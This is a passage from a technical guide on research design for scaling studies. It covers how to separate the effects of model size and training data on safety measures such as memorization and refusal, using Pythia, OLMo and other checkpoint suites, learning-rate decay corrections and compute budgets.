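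Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, show that such a mistake can exaggerate or reverse an effect, although researchers often assume that it only makes the effect look smaller. In their simulated data, women with more education had a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women. After adjustment for smoking, the difference grew to 13 points. More education lowered the risk of cancer by reducing smoking, and the adjustment removed this protective path while leaving the others.

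The same arithmetic applies to the two model sizes above. Suppose that a model's score for a harmful behaviour rises by half a point for every 0.01 fall in loss, and that the tenfold increase in size directly lowers the score by 4 points. The small model scores 30. The table compares it with two larger models.

| Model | Loss | Change through loss | Direct effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 2.22 | – | – | 30 |
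| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 2.03 | +9.6 | −4 | 35.6 |
| 10 billion parameters, 74 billion tokens | 2.22 | 0 | −4 | 26 |

The larger model shows 5.6 points more of the behaviour than the smaller one when both are trained on the same data, but 4 points less when they are matched on loss. A researcher who matched on loss to study what happens when a developer trains a larger model on the same text would wrongly report that size makes models safer, when it makes them more dangerous.

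Other direct effects give the other kinds of error:

| Direct effect of size | Effect with the same data | Effect at equal loss | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +13.6 | +4 | Too small |
| 0 | +9.6 | 0 | Disappears |
| −4 | +5.6 | −4 | Reversed |
| −12 | −2.4 | −12 | Exaggerated |

Smit and colleagues give a rule for predicting the error. Matching shrinks the measured effect if the blocked path and the remaining effect have the same sign, and exaggerates or reverses it if they have opposite signs. A researcher who has some idea of both signs can apply the rule before running any experiments.

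When a released large model has the same loss as a small one, something must have held the large one back, such as less text or lower-quality text. If that factor also affects the safety property, the comparison mixes its effect with the effect of size. In the example, only a shorter training run held the larger model back, and training length is assumed to affect the behaviour only through loss. This assumption is false for memorization. By the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the larger model in the matched pair has about 135 times as much storage for each training token, so the short run could make it leak far more of its training text.

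### When equal loss is the right comparison

Sometimes a researcher wants to know the direct effect. For example, a reviewer who suspects that a new safety benchmark only measures general ability may ask whether models of different sizes still score differently on it when they predict text equally well. Matching on loss suits that question if the models share their training text, tokenizer and final stage of training, and if the amount of data plausibly matters only through loss. The held-out text used to measure loss should resemble the task, such as code for a test of hacking or factual text for a test of hazardous knowledge.

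The conclusion would then be that, among models with equal loss on this text, the larger ones did more of X. It is best reported next to the fixed-data trend, because the difference between the two indicates how much of the size effect is due to better prediction.

| Question | What to fix | Suitable ladder | Remaining confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does extra capacity do, given the same text? | Training tokens and their order | Fixed data | Tokens per parameter fall as size rises; learning rate and depth may change |
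| What happens when size and data grow together? | Tokens per parameter and the source of text | Fixed ratio | Effects of size and data can cancel; larger models may repeat text |
| How should a developer spend a budget? | Compute, with or without use | Fixed compute | Size and data change in opposite directions; models at the ends are far from optimal |
| What will future models do? | Neither size nor data | The path of recent releases | Developers may change course, architecture, text or post-training |
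| Which released model is safer to use? | Prompts, settings and number of answers | None; test the models as released | Everything the developer changed, so no claim about size |
| Does size matter among equally good predictors? | Loss on a named text | Equal loss, with less data for larger models | Effects of data that bypass loss; skills that loss misses; the final training mix |

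## Using released checkpoints to separate size from data

To separate size from data, a study needs models of the same size trained on different amounts of text, which are expensive to train. Researchers who can't pretrain models can use released checkpoints for some of these. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through a run has as many parameters as the finished model but was trained on a tenth of the tokens. A family with checkpoints at every size therefore provides several token counts for each size, while its finished models provide only one.

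### Two ladders from Pythia

Pythia is well suited to separating size from data because its models of every size process 2,097,152 tokens per step, so checkpoints from the same step were trained on the same number of tokens. EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-70M* lists checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

Multiplying a model's exact parameter count by 20 and dividing by the tokens per step gives the step at which it reaches 20 tokens per parameter. The 1B model has 1,011,781,632 parameters, so it reaches that ratio after 20.2 billion tokens, at step 9,649. The nearest checkpoint is step 10,000.

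| Model | Exact parameters | Nearest checkpoint | Tokens so far | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter at the final step (300 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 70,426,624 | 512 | 1.07 billion | 15 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 162,322,944 | 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 26 | 1,800 |
| 410M | 405,334,016 | 4,000 | 8.39 billion | 21 | 740 |
| 1B | 1,011,781,632 | 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 21 | 300 |
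| 1.4B | 1,414,647,808 | 13,000 | 27.3 billion | 19 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | 26,000 | 54.5 billion | 20 | 110 |
| 6.9B | 6,857,302,016 | 65,000 | 136 billion | 20 | 44 |
| 12B | 11,846,072,320 | 113,000 | 237 billion | 20 | 25 |

The checkpoints in the third column form a fixed-ratio ladder, and the finished models form the usual fixed-data ladder. Running the same test on both estimates a + b from the checkpoints and a from the finished models.

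The two smallest models miss the target ratio because few checkpoints exist that early. A worse problem is that the 70M model is still warming up at its checkpoint, step 512. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that Pythia's learning rate climbs from zero over the first 1,430 steps. Choosing another ratio doesn't help if the ladder has to reach 12B, because the 12B model never gets past 25 tokens per parameter, and the 70M model passes that ratio at about step 850, still during warmup. It is better to drop the 70M model, or to build a shorter ladder at 100 tokens per parameter, which runs from step 3,000 of the 70M model to step 132,000 of the 2.8B.

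The same study leaves out Pythia-1B, partly because EleutherAI trained it in a different number format from the other Pythia models. Anyone who includes the model should check that the trend also holds without it.

### An effect that needs both size and data

Biderman and colleagues found a link between accuracy and term frequency in the larger Pythia models, which shows what the extra dimension can reveal. They gave the models multiplication problems with four worked examples and measured, in percentage points, how much more accurate each model was on numbers common in the training text than on rare ones.

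| Model | 27 billion tokens (step 13,000) | 82 billion tokens (step 39,000) | 300 billion tokens (step 143,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| 2.8B | 12.6 | 33.6 | 66.0 |
| 12B | 13.2 | 29.0 | 75.6 |

The effects of size and data on the gap depend on each other, and size matters much more when there is enough data. After 27 billion tokens, the 12B model's gap is only about 5 points larger than the 1B model's. Further training barely changes the 1B model's gap but makes the 2.8B model's gap five times as large. A researcher who had only the finished models would see the gap grow from 12.8 to 75.6 points and attribute the growth to size.

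The checkpoints on the diagonal from top left to bottom right have nearly the same ratio, at 27, 29 and 25 tokens per parameter. The gap rises along the diagonal from 7.8 to 33.6 to 75.6.

### A checkpoint is not a finished model

The main flaw in this method is that intermediate checkpoints have not finished their learning-rate decay. After warm-up, Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak at step 143,000. A model planned to stop at step 10,000 would have completed that decay by then, but the 1B model has barely begun it. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes more generally that a checkpoint halfway through a cosine run is not equivalent to a model from a run planned for a different length.

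Lowering the learning rate improves a model noticeably, so a checkpoint from partway through training performs worse than a model that finished its schedule on the same amount of text. On the fixed-ratio ladder above, this error also varies with model size. The checkpoints from 160M to 1.4B are within 2% of their peak learning rate, while the 2.8B model is at about 93% of its peak, the 6.9B at 62% and the 12B at 20%. Because the larger models are closer to the end of their schedules, the comparison will tend to exaggerate any improvement with size.

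Comparing all sizes at the same step avoids this, because each model is then at the same fraction of its peak learning rate. Pythia's checkpoints are therefore more reliable for estimating the size slope at several values of D than for estimating the data slope.

### How large the gap is

One estimate comes from averaging. The average of several recent checkpoints' parameters behaves somewhat like a model whose learning rate has fallen. Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues (2023), in *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training*, did this with the deduplicated Pythia models, averaging the last five checkpoints each time. These are the perplexities on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

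| Model | Step 48,000, original | Step 48,000, averaged | Step 141,000, original | Step 141,000, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19.33 | 18.34 | 16.71 | 16.50 |
| 2.8B | 15.37 | 14.60 | 12.70 | 12.59 |
| 6.9B | 14.25 | 13.55 | 11.70 | 11.61 |
| 12B | 13.35 | 13.09 | 10.91 | 10.84 |

At step 48,000, when the learning rate is still about 78% of its peak, averaging lowers perplexity by 5% in three of the four models. Near the end of training, the reduction is about 1%. For the 1B model, the early gain is more than a third of the improvement from the next 93,000 steps of training. Accuracy on LAMBADA also rose, from 46.9% to 50.3%.

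These figures probably understate the gap. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) found that averaging weights improved a 210-million-parameter model a great deal, but not as much as properly reducing the learning rate.

The gap can also change conclusions about scaling. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the compute-optimal model size grows with compute. One fitting method gave an exponent of 0.50 for checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens of training at a constant learning rate, which means that model size and data should grow equally. For a sample of those checkpoints after the learning rate had been lowered, the same method gave 0.60, which means that tokens per parameter should fall as compute grows. A second fitting method gave 0.70 in both cases.

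This evidence covers only loss and ordinary benchmarks, and safety properties could shift by more or less than these do. Rofin and colleagues found that forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall, so safety training could look more durable in an unfinished checkpoint than it would be in a finished model.

### Closing the gap

The most direct remedy is a short decay run. For example, a researcher can get a 1B model finished at step 10,000 by resuming from the checkpoint at step 8,000 and lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak over 2,000 steps. EleutherAI's tools can reconstruct the original batches, so the run can use the same text that the model saw next in its original training. The researcher also needs the optimizer's running averages, or has to let them rebuild before starting the decay.

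A reasonable length for the learning-rate decay is around 20% of training, the point at which Hägele and colleagues found that the benefit of a longer decay levelled off. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, a constant learning rate followed by such a decay gave an average benchmark score of 46.20, compared with 46.26 for a cosine schedule.

The correction takes little compute for small models. Biderman and colleagues report 4,830 A100 GPU-hours for the full Pythia-1B run, so 2,000 steps would take about 68. The same correction would take about 500 GPU-hours for the 2.8B model and 3,000 for the 6.9B. The 12B model would require the most compute, but its checkpoint needs the correction least.

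Averaging checkpoints takes almost no compute, but it can't be used for the small models, where it would help most. At step 4,000, the last five Pythia checkpoints go back almost to the start of training. Averaging only the larger models' checkpoints would add another difference between the models being compared.

A second remedy is to choose a suite whose developers kept the learning rate constant and lowered it only at the end. One long run can then supply several finished models, each made by lowering the rate from a different point in the run. The token counts have to include the tokens used while the rate was being lowered. *Survey of Optimizers* points out that the best peak rate may depend on the planned length of training, so these models aren't perfectly interchangeable with models from separate runs.

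If neither is possible, comparing a checkpoint with a finished model can at least show whether the gap matters for the property under study. For example, Cerebras-GPT 1.3B finished training on 26.3 billion tokens of the Pile, and Pythia 1.4B had seen 27.3 billion at step 13,000. Similar safety scores would suggest that the gap matters little, though the two families also differ in other ways. A cleaner check is to train Pythia 410M from scratch to 20 tokens per parameter with a full schedule, which would take about 70 A100 hours.

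Some researchers instead adjust the formula for loss to account for the learning-rate schedule. *Neural Scaling Universality* replaces the number of steps with the sum of the learning rates used so far, and leaves out the first one or two checkpoints because of warm-up. The same adjustment may not work for a safety score.

### Many checkpoints, few runs

Pythia's eight standard models have a total of 1,232 checkpoints, but these come from only eight training runs. All the checkpoints in a run share the same random starting point and order of text, and each continues training from the one before. If chance makes the 2.8B model unusually prone to stereotypes by step 50,000, it may well still be unusually prone to them at step 100,000.

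Suppose retraining a model with a new random seed typically changes its score by 2 points. Testing a hundred checkpoints of one run can show the shape of that run's curve in detail, but it doesn't reduce the 2 points of uncertainty about how a model of that size would score. A regression that treats every checkpoint as a separate observation will give much too narrow an interval for the slope on size.

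Biderman and colleagues trained one copy of each model because repeating the suite properly, with 25 seeds, would have cost about $10 million by their estimate. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added 45 runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and found results largely stable, with some exceptions. Researchers can use these runs to estimate roughly how much a new safety measure varies between seeds, but they have to assume that the variation is similar for larger models.

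Holding out whole model sizes is a fairer test of a fitted trend, because the test checkpoints then come from different training runs than those used in the fit. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 16 checkpoints from each of Pythia's eight sizes, fitted its formulas to the five smallest models and tested them on the three largest.

### Successive generations of a product

Product generations are an imperfect substitute for checkpoints, even when the models are similar in size and differ widely in training tokens. For example, Meta trained the first 7-billion-parameter Llama on 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion and Llama 3 8B on over 15 trillion.

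But Meta also changed the sources and filtering of the text, doubled the context length with each generation, and increased the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens with Llama 3. The newer text also contains more writing about AI, including chatbot output, and this alone could cause a difference in evaluation awareness between Llama 1 and Llama 3.

Generations of fully open models also differ in ways other than the amount of training text. Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 (2026) trained on 6 trillion tokens, has a different architecture and data mix from Olmo 3. Comparing generations can show whether a developer's models are getting safer, but it can't isolate the effect of training on more text.

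### Releases that vary both size and data

Gadre and colleagues released the most regular grid, with 104 models trained on three datasets. They trained four sizes, from 11 to 411 million parameters, at up to eight ratios each, from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They trained the 1.4-billion-parameter models at two ratios on each dataset, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models only at 20 tokens per parameter. A researcher can therefore estimate a data slope at 1.4 billion parameters but not at 6.9 billion.

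Gemstones has 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, trained at a constant learning rate on 350 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 2 billion. McLeish and colleagues also continued training from the checkpoints at every 10 billion tokens up to 100 billion, lowering the learning rate over 10% more tokens each time. The resulting models with 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters can be compared at exactly 22 tokens per parameter, using the versions trained on 11, 22 and 44 billion tokens. The 50-million-parameter models can't be included, because their first such version already has 220 tokens per parameter. The suite deliberately varies width and depth, so the models compared should have similar width-to-depth ratios.

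*OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) provides models with 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion tokens. The learning rate decays over the last fifth of each run, and benchmark scores visibly rise faster once the decay begins. Someone who compared the 240-billion-token checkpoint with the finished 300-billion-token model would wrongly attribute that faster rise to the extra data.

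For larger models, the best option is OLMo. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2*, the 7B and 13B models were trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and the 32B on up to 6 trillion, all with intermediate checkpoints. A comparison of the three sizes at about 100 tokens per parameter would use the checkpoints near 0.7, 1.3 and 3.2 trillion tokens. For the 7B model, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used checkpoints from 1 billion tokens to the end of the first training stage at about 4 trillion. It's best to use only first-stage checkpoints, because later stages change the training text. OLMo 3 has three stages, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the checkpoints for each separately.

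In 2026 the open project Marin released Delphi, a suite of models that includes one with 25 billion parameters trained on 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter. Marin's *About Delphi* points to public checkpoints for every model. Users should work out the tokens per parameter and the state of the learning rate for each checkpoint before treating the checkpoints as a grid of model sizes and token counts.

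Hubble is the better choice for passages repeated a known number of times. Kricheli and colleagues have released small models designed to cover many ratios of tokens per parameter.

Whether these models are large enough depends on the property. Carlini and colleagues measured memorization in a model with 125 million parameters. Lu and colleagues measured refusal in a 1-billion-parameter model after instruction training. For evaluation awareness, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concentrates on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. By those standards:

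| Release | Largest size with several token counts | Memorization | Refusal after safety training | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Yes | At one size only | Too small for a trend |
| Pythia | 12 billion | Yes | Yes, from about 1 billion | Large enough, but the text is from 2020 or earlier |
| Gemstones | 2 billion | Yes | At 1 and 2 billion | Lower end only |
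| OPEN-SCI-REF | 1.7 billion | Yes | At 1.3 and 1.7 billion | Lower end only |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delphi | 25 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A null result on evaluation awareness in Pythia would mean little, because its training data, the Pile, predates most writing about tests of language models. Researchers can't use any of these suites to measure resistance to data poisoning during pretraining, since the developers didn't add poisoned data.

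### The same safety training for every checkpoint

To study refusal and similar behaviours, a researcher has to post-train each checkpoint, because the developer's assistant versions start from the finished base models. Ai2's *Language models* provides the data, code and recipe for its post-training method, Tülu 3, which a researcher could shorten and apply to every checkpoint.

The fine-tuning examples, their order, the number of passes, the batch size and the chat format should be identical for every checkpoint. The learning rate is harder to standardize, because a rate that suits the 12B model may barely change the 160M model. One solution is to run the same small search at every checkpoint, choose the rate by a score other than the safety measure, and also report results at one common rate. Repeating the fine-tuning with a few seeds measures the noise from fine-tuning but not from pretraining.

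Fine-tuning at a low learning rate may also act as a partial decay run. If so, it would improve the unfinished checkpoints more than the finished ones and narrow the gap between them by an unknown amount. Doing the decay runs before fine-tuning avoids this problem.

Roberts and colleagues' finding in favour of overtraining still held after post-training, which gives some reason to think this kind of experiment is feasible with small models.

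### When the models are too weak

If a test is too hard for all the models being compared, their scores barely change with size or data, which can be mistaken for evidence that neither has an effect. The fully trained Pythia models score between 19% and 25% on LogiQA, a four-choice logic test, at every size from 70M to 12B. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, five of the eight sizes score exactly 36.5%, which suggests that each of them gives the same answer to every question.

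Training on more text doesn't necessarily raise a benchmark score. Nezhurina and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, after both 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens of one web dataset. A model of the same design scored 50% after 1 trillion tokens of a dataset with many instruction-like examples. The data slope on the first dataset looks like zero, but that may be because the model hadn't learned to handle multiple-choice questions.

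Safety tests have an additional problem, because an incompetent model can look safe. A 70-million-parameter model that replies to a request for bomb instructions with broken sentences has neither refused nor given instructions. A scorer should record refusals, useful harmful answers and incoherent replies separately. If incoherent replies fall as models grow, harmful answers will rise even if the models' tendency to comply doesn't change.

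Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 of 46 benchmarks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. A safety researcher can similarly test checkpoints on a harmless version of the task, such as giving instructions for baking bread, and leave out those that fail. The choice of which to leave out has to depend on the harmless task alone, since dropping models for their safety scores would distort the trend.

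Measuring probabilities instead of final answers can make some comparisons more informative. Marin's evaluations of Delphi use the probability that a model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, and the probability of the correct option can rise long before the model starts choosing it. But this method can't reveal an effect that small models don't have. In the multiplication results, the gap between common and rare numbers stayed below 13 points throughout the six published checkpoints of Pythia 1B, so a grid that stopped at that size would have missed the effect that appears at 2.8 billion parameters.

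## Designing and training a ladder that separates size from data

Released models cover only the sizes, token counts and texts that their developers chose. A researcher who wants to plant passages in the training text, or to compare finished models instead of checkpoints, may have to train a new set. The hardest decision is which combinations of N and D to train, because a badly chosen set can use as much compute as a good one without separating the effects of size and data.

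### Why one ratio is not enough

Suppose a team trains five models of different sizes, all at 20 tokens per parameter. D is always 20 times N, so log N and log D are collinear. If a safety score follows the equation y = constant + a log N + b log D, the team can estimate a + b, but slopes of +4 and −6 would fit the scores exactly as well as slopes of −8 and +6. Training more sizes or more seeds at the same ratio doesn't separate a from b.

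Pretraining loss is a slightly milder case, because its formula is curved. Kricheli and colleagues worked out how much the curvature helps. Putting D = kN into the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, where k is the ratio, gives

L = E + A/N^α + B/(k^β N^β)

If α and β are equal, the last two terms merge into one:

L = E + ψ/N^α, with ψ = A + B/k^α

This reduced formula has one coefficient, ψ, where the original had two. Runs at a single ratio determine ψ well but leave the split between A and B open. For example, take two versions of the formula with both exponents at 0.3:

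| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 |
| B | 400 | 891 |
| ψ at 20 tokens per parameter | 563 | 563 |
| Avoidable loss of a 1-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Avoidable loss of the same model at 400 tokens per parameter | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The two versions give matching predictions for every model size at 20 tokens per parameter, but the gains they predict from 20 times as much text differ by more than a factor of two.

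Real exponents tend to be close but not equal. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, 0.34 and 0.28, the size term shrinks a little faster than the data term as models grow. A tenfold rise in N shifts the balance between the terms by only 15%. The terms can be separated only by this shift, which ordinary noise can easily hide. Kricheli and colleagues calculated that, with one ratio and their own set of model sizes, the confidence interval for A is about 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ. They recommend reporting the reduced formula when all the runs share a ratio.

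### A test to run before training

Kricheli and colleagues use a design's condition number to measure how well it separates A from B. The condition number compares the combination of A and B that the runs determine best with the one they determine worst. Its square root is the ratio of the two standard errors, so their target of 100 allows the worst combination a standard error ten times that of the best.

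A quick screen needs only the planned ratios and a rough value for β. The researcher computes k^−β for each ratio, then the variance V of those numbers and the mean of their squares, m. The design passes if V is at least

τ = (1 + m)² / 100

With β = 0.28, raising the tokens-per-parameter ratios 20, 100 and 400 to the power −β gives 0.432, 0.275 and 0.187. The pair 20 and 400 passes, with V/τ = 1.22, but the pair 20 and 100 fails, with V/τ = 0.48.

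The screen treats the two exponents as equal, so it can rate a design as better or worse than it is. The exact check also uses the planned model sizes. For each run, let f = N^−α and g = D^−β. The sums of f² and g² over all the runs form the diagonal of a two-by-two matrix, and the sum of fg fills the other two entries. The condition number is the matrix's larger eigenvalue divided by its smaller one. The last two columns below apply this check to models with 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters, each trained at every ratio listed.

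| Ratios | V/τ (needs 1 or more) | Condition number with α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | Condition number with both at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 only | 0 | about 1,300 | infinite |
| 20 and 100 | 0.48 | 80 | 206 |
| 20 and 400 | 1.22 | 27 | 80 |

The ratios of 20 and 100 meet the target under the exact check, but only if the exponents differ by 0.06. A researcher who isn't confident of that difference should choose the wider spread, which meets the target either way.

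The target of 100 is a convention, and the condition number also depends on the units for N and D. To pass the screen, a design that starts from 20 tokens per parameter needs a 13-fold spread between its two ratios, and one that starts from 50 needs a 37-fold spread, but for a given spread, both estimate A with the same precision. Kricheli and colleagues applied the screen to 24 published designs, and 13 failed. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, so their fits separate size from data poorly but are not useless.

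For a safety score that follows the simple equation, the standard error of the data slope is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the spread, so going from a fivefold to a twentyfold spread makes the estimate almost twice as precise with the same number of runs. If the trend is straight, two ratios at the extremes give the most precise estimate for a given number of runs. A third ratio in between reduces precision somewhat but can reveal a curve. Kricheli and colleagues note that a formula with an interaction between size and data may need at least three ratios.

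### How strong the evidence is

The algebra holds for models of any size, but the practical benefit is less certain. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections, then fitted four scaling formulas to the results from two kinds of design. One design used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a two-dimensional grid of ten sizes and twelve amounts of data. Fits to the grid had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons when predicting the loss of models left out of both fits.

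The 1,500 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 50 combinations of text, formula and number of passes through the data, each fitted with 30 random seeds to the same trained models. The grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, which is still convincing at this scale. But it also covered a wider range of ratios, from roughly 0.2 to 55, so its advantage may come from that range as much as from its layout. On held-out models close to the narrow design's range, the grid had the lower error 72% of the time.

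Other tests were much closer. In a small trial at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the grid won 19 of 30 comparisons, or 63%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. Kricheli and colleagues also drew equal-sized subsets from ten public releases of training results. Two-dimensional subsets won 50% of their comparisons with subsets that had failed the screen, and 47% on the five releases made up of fully trained models.

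All of these tests measure how well a formula predicts pretraining loss. A design can do well on them without separating size from data, so near parity on public releases doesn't mean that a single ratio is enough to estimate two slopes. On Wikipedia text, for example, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.36, which would put most extra compute into data. The grid implied 0.68, which would put most of it into size, but the grid's fit also put the irreducible loss at zero, so its exponent isn't reliable either. No test covered a safety property, and the study did not train models at the two ratios it recommends.

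### A budget for six runs

At a fixed ratio, a model four times larger costs 16 times as much to train. For the three sizes above at ratios of 20 and 400, 6ND gives these costs:

| Parameters | 20 tokens per parameter | 400 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ (2 billion tokens) | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ (40 billion tokens) |
| 400 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ (8 billion tokens) | 3.8 × 10²⁰ (160 billion tokens) |
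| 1.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁰ (32 billion tokens) | 6.1 × 10²¹ (640 billion tokens) |

The full grid takes 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, and the largest model's long run accounts for 89% of them. The other five runs take 7.4 × 10²⁰. At the speed Biderman and colleagues reported for Pythia-1B, the full grid would take about 18,000 A100 GPU-hours and the other five runs about 2,000.

The five runs still contain what the simple equation needs. All three sizes appear at 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a + b. The two smaller sizes appear at both ratios, which gives b, and subtracting one from the other gives a. If a new seed again typically changes a score by 2 points, the standard errors, in points per tenfold rise, would be:

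| Design | Compute | Size slope (a) | Data slope (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six runs, one seed | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Five runs, one seed | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Five runs, three seeds each | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Dropping the run that uses the most compute loses almost no precision on the size slope. Using part of the saved compute for extra seeds gives a much better estimate than the full grid, with a third of the compute.

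This design assumes that extra data has the same effect on the 1.6-billion-parameter model as on the smaller ones. If the data slope is −6 at every size, training the largest model on 20 times as much text would lower its score by 7.8 points. If the slope weakens to −2 at that size, the drop would be only 2.6 points, and the five runs would not reveal the difference. The Pythia results on common and rare numbers give reason to doubt this assumption, since the effect of further training there depended heavily on model size. Souly and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they varied the ratio only at their two smallest sizes.

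Training the 100- and 400-million-parameter models at both ratios partly tests whether the data slope stays constant across sizes. If the slope differs clearly between these two models, there is no good reason to expect it to stay constant up to 1.6 billion parameters. This check is the main reason to keep the 400-million-parameter model's long run, which makes up about half of the reduced budget.

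A compromise is to train the largest model a second time at 80 tokens per parameter, which takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. But with 2 points of noise between seeds, a single pair of runs that differ fourfold in tokens per parameter measures the data slope at that size with a standard error of 4.7 points, so it would detect only a very large change.

These sizes might suit a study of memorization, but they are too small to show a trend in refusal or evaluation awareness. Making every model ten times larger multiplies the compute by 100, so even the five-run design would take 7.4 × 10²² operations. Before committing to that, a team can train the cell that needs the least compute and check that its score is neither at chance nor at the maximum.

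### How untuned settings misled Kaplan and colleagues

A good choice of N and D isn't enough if some of the models train badly. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88. With ten times the compute, the model would be 7.6 times as large but train on only 1.3 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of about 0.5, which means multiplying both model size and the amount of text by 3.2. They suspected that Kaplan and colleagues got a higher exponent because they hadn't matched the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run.

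Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs, on 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the older result, then corrected one thing at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size | Best tokens per parameter across compute budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
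| Last layer included in compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates. It accounts for about 10% of total compute for the larger models in this range but about 90% for the smallest, so the estimates greatly understated the compute that small models used.

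Kaplan and colleagues also warmed up the learning rate for 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, in every model. For small models, this was at least as long as the ideal training run. These models had to train past their ideal length to finish warm-up, which made it look as if they needed a great deal of data.

Every model also used the same batch size, about half a million tokens, so the small models got only a few hundred updates in a compute-optimal run. When Porian and colleagues instead chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size, the exponent fell to 0.50.

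That final set-up kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so decay can't be essential to the result of Hoffmann and colleagues. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03. These findings aren't a reason to leave decay out of a ladder, because it lowers the loss, and by more as compute grows. McLeish and colleagues, however, found that decay changed the same exponent under one fitting method, so its effect on a trend may depend on the analysis.

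All three real causes did the most harm to the smallest models and mattered less as size grew, so the resulting error looks like an effect of size. In the six-run budget above, a warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens would take up almost 80% of the shortest run and 0.25% of the longest. If undertrained models leak less text, for example, a researcher who used the same warm-up for every run could find that memorization rises with size only because the learning rate was badly set.

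### Settings whose best values change across the grid

Giving every model the same settings sounds like the way to make sure that only N and D differ. But a setting that suits one cell can be a poor choice in another. Bergsma and colleagues give rules for two that depend on the amount of data, the batch size and the weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. For the common AdamW optimizer, their rule for weight decay is

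best weight decay = batch size / (learning rate × D × τ)

Here τ is the fraction of the run that the final parameters average over, and it should fall as 1/√(D/N). This τ is unrelated to the threshold in the screen. The best batch size grows roughly as D^0.4.

When a model of a given size is trained at 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20, D is 20 times larger and τ should be 4.5 times smaller. If the batch size and learning rate stay the same, the best weight decay is 4.5 times lower. If the batch size also rises by the recommended factor of 3.3, the weight decay needs to fall by only about a quarter. The settings have to be adjusted together, because changing only one can make things worse.

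Some of these choices matter more than others. In a 111-million-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, tuning the weight decay lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805. Batch size had a much larger effect in a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A batch eight times larger than the best one raised the loss from 2.563 to 2.649. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, that model would need about 70% more text to make up the difference.

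The learning rate also has to change with model size. Bergsma and colleagues tuned it on a small model and used a method called μP to scale it down for wider ones. They note that other researchers have found that the best rate falls as D grows even with μP, and they adjust the weight decay instead of the learning rate.

Tuning every cell separately would take a lot of compute. Ten trial runs of the 100-million-parameter model use less than 2% of the five-run budget at 20 tokens per parameter, but a third of it at 400. It takes less compute to tune at 20, use the rules above to predict the settings for 400, and check the prediction with three or four runs of the smallest model. On a ladder that reaches 400, this is safer than tuning only at 20. Porian and colleagues tuned only at 20 and argue that this made little difference to their results, but they were looking for the best ratio, and most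 of their optimal models were close to 20.

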